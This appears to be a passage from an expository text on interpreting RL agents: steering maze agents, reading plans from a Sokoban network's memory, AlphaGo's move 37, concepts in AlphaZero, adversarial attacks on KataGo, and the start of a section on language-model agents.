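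Next they built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one item in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. The researchers then added the same number to every activation in one layer. Adding 4.8 made it go to the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key 52% of the time. The agent could mostly still move around, even after such a crude edit.

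The researchers have a partial explanation. In this layer, strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise toward zero as it collects items. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. Adding a constant therefore makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. The researchers don't know why subtracting a constant leads the agent to the red key.

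They tested this by setting the activations to zero in three of the four arms, which should make those arms look finished. The agent then went to the remaining arm every time. When they shuffled the items, it still avoided the arms with zeroed activations. This is stronger evidence than the constant offsets gave, because zero is a normal value for these activations, whereas the offsets may push the network into states that never arise in play.

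So an edit that sends the agent to the green key may have changed which stage of the game the network responds to, or which places it treats as still worth visiting, rather than making green keys its goal. Most of these results come from one saved version of one small network, and other networks may work differently.

### Training on the mazes where the agent does worst

The edits redirect an agent after training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to prevent the wrong goal from developing, using the regret method described in connection with CoinRun. In symbols, that method seeks the policy that achieves

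min over policies of [ max over mazes of (best possible return − the policy's return) ]

Some randomly generated mazes have no path to the cheese, so every policy gets a return of zero in them. A program that picked the mazes with the lowest return could keep picking these, and the agent would learn nothing. The regret method avoids them because even the best policy fails there, which makes their regret zero.

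Their three test games closely resemble the experiments above. In the first, the cheese is usually in one corner of the maze. In the second, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the game tests which one the agent goes to when they are apart. The third has 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rare ones that reveal whether the agent is hoarding keys. With so few chests, agents rarely got a high return by luck, so the program underestimated their regret in this game.

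In the corner game, ordinary training needed about 10% of the mazes to have the cheese outside the corner. Every version of the regret method worked with 1%, and some worked with far less. In the dish game, training for much longer made the ordinary method only slightly more reliable.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested agents on 122 mazes that differed only in the cheese's position. Agents trained with weaker methods, or with fewer informative mazes, reached the cheese in some squares but not in others. Better training increased the number of squares where they succeeded. An agent can therefore learn to go to the cheese in one part of the maze but ignore it in another, which a test with only one new cheese position could miss.

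## Sokoban: plans held in an agent's internal state

Editing the maze network changed where the mouse went, but didn't show whether the network computes a route before the mouse starts moving. The puzzle game Sokoban is better suited to that question. The player has to push four boxes onto four target squares in a small warehouse. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free, but the player can't pull boxes.

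This makes some mistakes permanent. A box in a corner stays there, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box may also block a corridor that the player needs later. Such a mistake can even earn a reward, if the player pushes the nearest box onto the nearest target and cuts off the others. In a typical version, the player earns 10 for finishing the level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target, and loses 1 for each box pushed off a target and 0.1 for every step.

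### Three memory updates before each move

Programs that plan usually have a model of the game, which they use to simulate moves before making one. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent that has no such model and no search procedure. It has a recurrent network, with a memory laid out like the board. Each of the network's three layers stores a list of 32 numbers for every square, and each update lets neighbouring squares affect one another. The network runs three updates, called ticks, before every move:

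new z = U(U(U(old z, board), board), board)

Here z is the internal state and U is one update of all three layers. The network then computes a probability for each of the four directions. Guez and colleagues trained it with an actor-critic method on 900,000 levels. It solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for the best network without memory. On levels with seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by only 3.5%.

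In earlier examples, agents needed memory because they couldn't see everything. A Sokoban agent sees the whole board, so with a table of the best move for every possible board, it could play without remembering anything from earlier moves. Such a table is impractical, so the network has to work out its moves with a limited amount of computation. Memory lets it continue that work from one move to the next.

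Guez and colleagues tested this by making the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, but the network kept updating its memory. On medium-difficulty levels, this raised the success rate by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network did not improve. The researchers treated such behaviour as evidence of planning and chose not to define planning by the network's inner workings. That leaves room for doubt, since a large collection of rules of thumb might also do better with more computation.

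### Walking in circles

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the agent and noticed that it sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box. The board is then as it was before, but the agent makes a different move because its memory has changed. A rule that gave one fixed action for each board would repeat the circle forever.

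Every step costs 0.1, so the circling looks like a fault. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that it gives the network time for more updates before a push that can't be undone. They tested this in several ways:

- They recorded 13,702 of these cycles and found that most began in the first five steps of a level.
- Making the agent stand still for six steps first removed about three quarters of the early cycles.
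- When a cycle was about to begin, they made the agent stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the path it would have taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps.
- They trained new agents that could choose to stand still at a lower cost than moving. The cheaper standing still was, the more often it replaced circling, while the total time spent on the two stayed about the same.

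Any of these tests could have contradicted this claim about the agent's purpose, so it is much better supported than most such claims that researchers have drawn from saliency maps. The tests show that the extra updates matter, rather than the walking. They don't quite show that the agent circles to gain time, because an agent that just wandered until its plan was ready would behave in much the same way.

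The agent also circles until time runs out when a level has become unsolvable. Someone watching the screen therefore can't tell from the circling alone whether the agent is still working out a solution or the level can no longer be solved.

### Reading future moves from the memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent's internal state. They define an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The definition doesn't specify how the agent makes these predictions, so an agent without an explicit world model can qualify.

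They guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of facts about single squares, and chose two to look for:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

The answer to each is up, down, left, right or never. After the agent finished an episode, the researchers labelled every earlier board with what the agent went on to do.

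Next they trained probes to predict these labels. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from a network's activations. Theirs gives each answer k a score

score(k) = w(k) · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square, and w(k) is a list of 32 weights for that answer. The highest score wins. With five possible answers, a probe has just 160 weights, far too few to solve the puzzle by itself.

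As a check, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the board instead of the memory, and it did much worse. Probes that could also read the eight surrounding squares were hardly better than those that read only one. So the network stores its information about a square's future at that square's position in the memory.

### How the plan grows

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows tended to form paths from boxes to targets, and often formed a complete solution very early in the episode. The arrows for the agent's movements contained more mistakes than those for the boxes, but later updates corrected almost all of these mistakes.

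Some paths grew from a box toward a target, others grew from a target back toward a box, and several could grow at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem and can greatly reduce the number of routes to search. With three choices at each step, there are 59,049 ten-step routes from one end, but only 486 five-step routes from the two ends combined.

In one level, the first plan was to push a box to a nearby target by the shortest route, down a corridor. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent couldn't have got behind it to push it the rest of the way. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans. It may be, but these are selected examples from levels designed to make plans easy to see. A network that simply replaced rough guesses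 with better ones would produce similar pictures.

Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and used the probes to read its plan after each tick. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well as the ticks passed. Among saved versions of the network from early in training, those with more readable plans also gained more from waiting.

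Taufeeque and colleagues found the same pattern in the circling agent. They measured plan quality with the F1 score, which falls when arrows are wrong or missing. On hard levels, the plan for the boxes scored 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes where the agent wasn't circling. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them.

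### Making the agent take the longer route

A probe can read information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the memory to see whether the agent's behaviour would change. To make the network represent a square as having answer k, they added the probe's weights for that answer to the numbers stored there:

new g = g + w(k)

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent, and in another 200 they were for a box. Each set was made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection. The researchers added the "never" weights to squares on the short route, and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route.

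As a baseline, they repeated the edits with random weights from untrained probes, scaled to about the same size. The table gives the success rate for edits to each layer.

| Route | Weights added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's | Random probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's | Trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's | Random probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

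Even random probes often sent the agent the long way round, so the trained probes' success rates are best judged against theirs. The random weights presumably damaged whatever the network had stored about the short route. Results also varied widely between random probes. For the agent's route in layer 3, the standard deviation was 37.9 points, so at least one of the five random probes must have succeeded in well over half of the levels. Compared with the random baseline, the result for boxes is strongest in layer 3, where the trained probes succeeded 80.6% of the time and the random ones almost never. In layer 1, the gap is only about 25 points.

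### Weaker effects on harder levels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on standard hard levels, where the most obvious push usually fails. They edited the agent's memory at one step and checked whether the next move changed as intended.

| Probe | Average over the alternative directions | At least one alternative works |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box's next push | 49.3% | 82.5% |
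| Direction of the agent's next step | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The agent's own route, which had been the easier one to change in the hand-built levels, was now very hard to change. The two experiments measure different things, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But Taufeeque and colleagues also report that adding the probe's weights, as Bush and colleagues did, wasn't precise enough to show an effect on these levels, so they had to adjust the size of each edit to the values already there.

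Part of the explanation may be that the network resists bad plans. It often didn't follow an edit that would have left a box permanently stuck, which is why the second column counts any alternative that works. If the researchers stopped editing partway through a poor route, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. They changed only one square at a time, so the rest of the memory still held the original plan.

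### Channels that store pushes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that much of the plan can be read without a probe. The three layers have 32 channels each, and each channel is a grid of numbers. The researchers inspected all 96 grids. In some, the value is high on each square from which the agent will push a box down. They call 59 of the channels path channels, of which 20 represent box pushes, 10 represent the agent's steps and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37, 16 mark objects or pick out the next move, and 21 remain unexplained.

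Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, while others cover pushes 10 to 50 steps away. This separation is useful when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then the information passes to a short-term channel.

To check that these channels carry the plan, the researchers erased their values from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%.

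Editing the channels also worked better than editing based on probes. Changing the box channels produced the intended move 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the probes. For the agent channels, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. A probe uses any number that helps it predict, including ones that only correlate with the plan, so an edit based on a probe changes some of those too.

### How the network extends a path and abandons it

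Within the network, small grids of weights called kernels determine how each square's neighbours affect its next value. Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that extend paths. In a much simplified form, the value h for "push right" on square x of a row changes like this:

new h(x) = squash[ f × h(x − 1) + b × h(x + 1) + e(x) ]

The function "squash" keeps the result within a fixed range, and f and b are positive weights. The term e(x) comes from the board and is positive beside a box or a target and negative at a wall. A positive value next to a box spreads to the right through f, and a positive value next to a target spreads to the left through b. If the two meet, they form a complete path. Other kernels let a path turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so the network tends to extend a path straight while it can.

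The same weights can remove a path that leads to a dead end. If h is negative at a wall, the b term lowers the value of the square before it, and then of the square before that. In one level, a path growing back from the target reached a fork, went straight on, turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative values spread back toward the fork, and a path grew along the other branch instead. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the bad path remained, and the network's plan was to push the box through the wall.

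They repeated this edit at similar points in 512 levels. It stopped the neighbouring part of the path from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because those channels also use negative values to choose between paths. When two directions compete on the same square, each lowers the other's value until the stronger one wins.

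The kernels therefore contain part of a model of the game. They encode that pushing a box right moves it one square right, and that a box can't enter a wall. The network learned this in training, without engineers programming it in, and the researchers found the same main mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random starting weights.

They also found out why the agent usually takes the shortest route. A path grows by only a few squares per tick, so the shortest one usually connects first and then suppresses the others. The network doesn't seem to give longer routes lower values, even though each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The researchers loaded the memory with two unfinished paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares to go and the shorter had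 two, it chose the shorter. It is reasonable to describe the agent as preferring short routes in ordinary levels, but the network favours the path that it completes first.

### What an early move is for

Suppose the agent starts a level by walking away from the nearest box. An observer watching the screen can't tell whether it is heading for another box, making room for a later push, or circling while its plan develops. With access to the agent's memory, the observer can see which box it is going to push and onto which target before it touches any box, without having to wait for a revealing move as they would in the T-shaped corridor. The box probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

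This lets an observer test a claim about the purpose of a single move. If the agent is walking left to get behind a certain box, then changing that box's planned route should also change where the agent walks. The observer also doesn't need the agent to explain itself, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning.

But a plan only explains a move in terms of what comes later in the plan. It doesn't explain why the agent puts boxes on targets. The evidence on this is better than it was for the coin in CoinRun, because the targets were in different places in every training level and the network starts paths from the targets wherever they are. Still, covering the last target always completed the level and earned the reward of 10, so an agent pursuing any one of these three goals would make the same plans.

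Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself reasons toward a goal. *Pacing outside the box*, an online post on their earlier work, had already used the term. But in their 2024 paper they reported, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value, because they had looked for a value attached to each plan and hadn't found one. They now argue that the path channels act somewhat like Q values, since their activations rise near targets and fall near obstacles.

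The kernels are strong evidence that the network builds and corrects plans. The comparison with Q values is weaker evidence, because the channels leave out the step cost that the reward includes. Whether the network has its own goal depends on how complete a value function one thinks a goal requires, and Taufeeque and colleagues concede that the network's value function differs from the training reward.

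### A small board and a convenient memory

This agent was unusually easy to interpret for several reasons. The playable board has only 64 squares, nothing on it is hidden, and each push has a predictable result. The agent's memory is also laid out like the board, so the researchers knew where to look for information about each square. They would not have known this if the network had mixed everything together in one long list of numbers.

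They also had to choose what to look for. A probe for box pushes can find a plan made of box pushes, but not one that the network represents in some other way. The choice is fairly obvious in Sokoban, but it would be much less so for an agent that runs a business or holds a conversation.

Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a network without memory that plays Sokoban, and preliminary evidence in a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Other researchers have found signs of look-ahead in a chess network. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain when their agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

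The agent also struggles on larger boards. The final part of the network accepts only boards of the original size, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe. The agent then solved 64 of 484 levels that were longer and wider than any in training. It solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but no larger, however long it waited. The researchers later found that the path values faded with distance. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. Nobody could have told from watching the agent get stuck that the signal was too weak.

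Two papers from 2026 build on this work. One, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, lists Bush and colleagues' findings among the points to check when AI agents do their own research. That suggests other researchers take the findings seriously, but it isn't new evidence about Sokoban agents.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applies the probes for the agent's moves to new Sokoban networks that do different amounts of computation per step. At first, a network with four layers has more of its future path in memory than one with two. The smaller network catches up over the first few steps and solves almost as many levels, which fits the idea that it continues planning while it moves. Someone who read the smaller network's memory only at the first step would miss part of a plan that appears there a few moves later.

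## Go and chess: policies that play better than people

The Sokoban agent had no separate search procedure, so it had to plan inside its network. Programs for Go and chess usually combine a trained network with a search through possible future moves, and the best are far stronger than any person. When such a program makes a strange move, a spectator can't easily tell whether it is a blunder or a move too good for people to understand.

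In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi entirely by playing against itself.

### How the network and the search choose a move

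Google DeepMind describes AlphaGo as having a policy network, which selects the next move, and a value network, which predicts the winner. AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games between experts and then improved by playing against versions of itself. AlphaZero has a single network with two outputs:

(P, v) = f(position)

P gives a probability for each move, and v is the expected result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The program then runs a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search:

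1. Start at the current position and follow the most promising moves until reaching a position that the search hasn't examined yet.
2. Run the network on that position to get its P and v.
3. Use v to update the average value Q of every move on the way there.
4. Repeat this many times, then play the move that the search has tried most often.

Each repetition is called a visit. The most promising move is the one with the highest score, which in the usual version is

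score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

where N is the number of visits to the position, n(a) is the number that went on to try move a, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. It has tried move A 80 times, with P = 0.7 and Q = 0.50, and move B 5 times, with P = 0.05 and Q = 0.60. A scores 0.59 and B scores 0.68, so the search tries B next, although the network thought A fourteen times as likely. If B's average stays higher, B eventually gets the most visits and the program plays it.

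(AlphaGo also judged positions by quickly playing the rest of the game many times, which Discover's *Go, Go AlphaGo* compares to imagination.)

In training, AlphaZero runs 800 of these simulations per move and adjusts P toward the moves that the search favored. The network learns to guess those moves without searching, so the next search starts from better guesses.

The name "policy network" is a little misleading, because the program's policy, the rule that picks its moves, includes the search as well as the network. Studying the network alone leaves out part of the reason for a move. But the search records the continuations it examined, so an observer can at least see how the program predicted the game would continue.

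### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's move 37 was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players usually avoid shoulder hits that far in because they let the opponent take the territory between the stone and the edge.

A speaker quoted by Google Arts & Culture says that the move went against all conventional teaching, and that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose it. That number measures how unusual the move was for a person, not how good it was. A search that starts from such a low probability takes a long time to consider the move. With c = 1, after 10,000 visits, the second term of the score is 0.01 for an untried move with P = 0.0001, and 0.009 for a favourite with P = 0.7 that the search has already tried 8,000 times. If both moves had the same estimated value, the search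 would try the unlikely one only after about 10,000 visits.

Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reported after the game that AlphaGo had made several creative moves that surprised the expert commentators. Bailey's *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) says that move 37 shocked the commentators at first, but they then began calling it "beautiful" and "creative". Lee thought about his reply for 15 minutes. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, until a move of this kind changed his mind.

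In the usual account, the purpose of the move became clear later, when fighting spread from another part of the board and the stone proved useful. AlphaGo won the game. This account may be right, but it relies on hindsight. A stone that far from the edge is likely to end up near some later fight, and AlphaGo's value estimate predicted only who would win, not which fight would decide the game. A better test would be to return to the position, put the stone somewhere else, and have strong programs play many continuations. If the stone was there for that fight, AlphaGo's side should do worse without it, both overall and in that part of the board.

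### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested whether its network still represented concepts that people use in chess. They trained simple probes, similar to the ones for Sokoban, to predict these concepts from the network's activations at each layer and at many points in training. The concepts included the scores that the conventional chess program Stockfish 8 gives for features such as king safety, and 116 more that they wrote themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops.

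The probes recovered many of these concepts. For example, a probe after ten layers accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. McGrath and colleagues separately predicted AlphaZero's value estimate from a weighted sum of concepts to see when each concept began to matter.

| Training steps (of 1 million) | What the network had learned |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material, meaning which pieces each side has, begins to affect the value estimate |
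| 25,000 to 60,000 | Standard opening moves |
| 32,000 onward | King safety, threats and mobility begin to affect the value estimate |
| 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces are close to those in chess books |

Before seeing these results, Kramnik made his own assessment from random samples of 100 games between versions at different stages of training. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had a crude sense of material, that this flaw was largely gone by 32,000 steps, and that the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety. His assessment matches the table well.

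The network's preferences also depended partly on chance. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times from different random starting weights and compared its replies to a common opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two of the networks gave a knight move probabilities of 93% and 89%, while the other two gave a pawn move 89% and 86%. In chess theory, there is little difference between the two replies. There may be no better explanation for each network's preference than its starting weights.

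McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes, unlike the edits to the Sokoban agent's memory, show only correlation. One probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead before the search begins.

### Looking ahead without a search

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied its policy network with no search attached. The network is a transformer, the design that language models use, and it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. They found three kinds of evidence that it looks ahead:

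- Replacing the activations on one square, much as the maze researchers swapped channels, had an unusually large effect when a later move in the best line would go to that square.
- Some attention heads, which carry information between squares, connected the squares of later moves with those of earlier ones.
- A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

The 92% applies only to positions where Leela finds a single best line. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to judge without considering future moves. Their results show that the network can look ahead, but not how often it does so in an ordinary game. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers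 more than one line. How it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Unlike McGrath and colleagues, who looked for concepts that people already had, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people might not have and tried to teach them to top players. Their paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, came out in 2023 and appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2025.

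They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each one, they compared the line that the search chose with worse lines that it had considered, and looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separated the two:

make the sum of |vᵢ| as small as possible, with v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ stands for the activations in the chosen line and z⁻ for those in a worse line. Keeping the sum small makes most entries of v zero, so the concept depends on only a few activations.

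This produced too many candidates, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested whether it chose better moves in other positions that illustrated the same concept. Only 2.4% of the concepts passed. They then removed 27.1% of those that passed because patterns in human games could describe them as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games could.

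The grandmasters were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried the puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues don't say which results belong to which player.

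| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each phase | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, together going from 13 correct solutions out of 52 to 24, but the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so we can't tell whether the players learned the particular concepts or just learned to distrust the natural-looking move. Schut and colleagues made this comparison only for the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved much less when it trained on random positions. The new puzzles may also have been easier. On the other hand, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose something else, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

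One puzzle shows how a sensible move can look pointless. AlphaZero moved its bishop to g5, with a retreat to e3 to follow if Black's pawn attacked it. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3. That seems more efficient, but going to g5 first provokes Black into moving a pawn to h6, which weakens the black king's position. In one continuation, White can then sacrifice its queen and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't moved. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called the move clever.

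Schut and colleagues suggest that some of AlphaZero's play looks strange because of how it was trained. A person who is winning usually simplifies the position to finish quickly and avoid mistakes. AlphaZero's training doesn't penalize long games, so AlphaZero sometimes chooses a slower win, and someone watching might think it had missed the quick one.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

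KataGo is a Go program trained much like AlphaZero. Even without search, it plays about as well as a top-100 European player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary specifically to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

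The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules KataGo had trained with. This tactic was partly a technicality, and Wang and colleagues blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result.

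They then trained a second adversary, which found a more serious weakness. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. The table shows the results against KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
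|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, so searching longer isn't a practical solution.

The adversary itself loses to amateur Go players. Its strategy is simple enough for a person to copy. A Go expert on the team studied the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of online games without help from a computer. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a human professional almost certain to win.

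KataGo misjudges whether its stones are safe, but unlike the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, it shows no sign of pursuing anything other than a win. It learned by playing against itself, and two players with the same weakness are unlikely to exploit it.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games in one test, even though KataGo was using very little search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

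Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network used a local rule to assess whether a group was safe, and that this rule failed for large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against every version.

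| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on rings, version of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on rings, version of December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on rings, version of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
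| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to attack, but none made it safe. The adversary with the long ring won only 4% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Each defence that trained the network against particular attacks also worked well against those attacks. But the training didn't carry over to slightly different rings, which a person would handle in the same way. The transformer's failure suggests that convolution isn't the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, though they can't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks.

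### A deep move or a pointless one

In the gift attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, and the adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost. KataGo does this even though its network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids. Giving up the stones wouldn't have helped KataGo even if the recapture had been legal.

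Move 37 and the gift would both puzzle a strong player. Move 37 was hard to understand because the people watching weren't good enough at Go to see what it might achieve. The gift achieves nothing, and KataGo presumably plays it because it is following a pattern that works in other positions. But someone who remembers move 37 could easily assume that the gift is part of a deep plan.

KataGo's reputation doesn't help to tell the two apart, because it comes from games where its blind spot didn't matter. Its estimated chance of winning doesn't help either, since it stays close to 100% until just before KataGo loses the ring. The lines from its search are more useful, but the same network evaluates the position at the end of each line. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the lines will appear to justify the move that leads there.

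Playing the position out against someone who is trying to refute the move is more reliable. The grandmasters could do this in their heads for AlphaZero's bishop move by checking what happened after each reply. In Go, an adversary trained to expose mistakes found ones that even a search with ten million visits often missed.

Another test is to change the position so that the supposed purpose disappears. If the bishop goes to g5 to weaken the black king's defences, AlphaZero should be less likely to play the move when the king is on the other side of the board. If it is just as likely to play the move, the explanation is wrong, even if the move is good.

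A network can also find a good move but not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats the look-ahead tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where Leela's output gives the right move too little weight. It concludes that the look-ahead still operates on these puzzles, but the network's learned preferences for certain kinds of move override it. Someone who used the correct line in Leela's activations to predict its move would therefore be wrong.

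## Language-model agents: reading purpose from long records

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, often on tasks whose results a program can check. When engineers connect it to other programs, it can search the web, run code and edit files. An agent built this way leaves a record of its actions, like the list of moves in a chess game, but it also writes sentences about what it is doing, sometimes for hours, that people can read.

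### Tokens as actions

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its policy has the same parts as a game agent's:

- The state is the text so far, which includes the instructions, everything the model has written and everything that other programs have returned.
- The action is the next token. Some strings of tokens form a tool call, such as a web search, which another program carries out. It is often easier to treat the whole call as one action.
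- The policy is the network's probability for each possible next token, π(next token | text so far).

The program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probabilities multiply, as in any trajectory, so even if each token in a 500-token answer had a probability of 0.99, the model would produce that exact answer less than once in 100 attempts.

The text of an arithmetic question is the whole state, but an agent working on a website sees only part of the state, because the pages it hasn't opened matter too. Like the game agents with memory, it acts on its latest observation together with what it has kept from before. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) treat such an agent's memory as the text the network is given, what the network learned in training, and anything the agent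 can look up.

A standard language model can recompute from the text everything it carries from one token to the next, so the same network given the same text produces the same probabilities. In this respect, its record is more complete than that of the Sokoban agent, which kept its plans in a memory that wasn't visible on the board. But the probabilities also depend on billions of weights, and whatever made one output more likely than another may not appear in the text.

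### One reward for thousands of tokens

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems. A model received a reward of 1 if the final number was right and appeared inside a pair of answer tags, and 0 otherwise, with no reward for intermediate steps.

One of the algorithms they used, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times. It then gives each answer an advantage, which in its simplest form is

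A = reward − average reward for the group

and changes the network's parameters in the direction

sum over all tokens of [ ∇ log π(token | text before it) × A ]

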